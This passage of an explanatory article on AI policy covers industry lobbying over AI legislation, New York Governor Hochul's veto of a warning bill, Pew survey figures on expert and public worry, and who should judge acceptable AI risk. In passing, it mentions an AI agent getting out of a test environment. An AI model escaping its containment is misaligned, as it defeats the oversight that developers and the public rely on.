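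The companies disagree about legislation, which limits their influence. According to Gold and Wu, in September 2026 OpenAI was the developer most in favour of the Senate's talks on AI legislation, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks might let the industry police itself. Legislators can ask each developer what is wrong with a rival's proposal.

Proving that lobbying caused a decision is as hard as proving that a hearing did. Hochul's reason for vetoing the warning bill resembled the lobbyists' argument that it might be unconstitutional. She also objected that it covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied her, so the film industry may have influenced her as much as OpenAI did. Or she may have accepted the argument simply because it was a good one. Assemblyman Clyde Vanel, the bill's other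 sponsor, hopes to negotiate a compromise with her in 2027.

### Does the public know enough?

Expertise seems to make little difference to whether people worry that the government will not regulate AI enough. In the Pew survey, 56% of the more than 1,000 AI experts questioned had this worry, compared with 58% of the public. The experts were still far more optimistic about AI, with 56% expecting it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of other adults. Some critics conclude that public opinion should count for little in AI safety, because few voters could explain how an agent gets out of a test environment. The similar levels of worry about regulation are partial evidence against that conclusion.

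The objection is stronger on details. A survey can't establish whether a test for biological weapons works, or what score should stop a release, and an assembly would struggle to do so in three weekends. But somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, and engineers have no special authority on that. When OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer told New York's council that even a 1% chance of catastrophe was unacceptable, she made a judgement that any voter could share or dispute. The public needs experts who don't work for OpenAI to answer the technical question of whether its models meet that standard.
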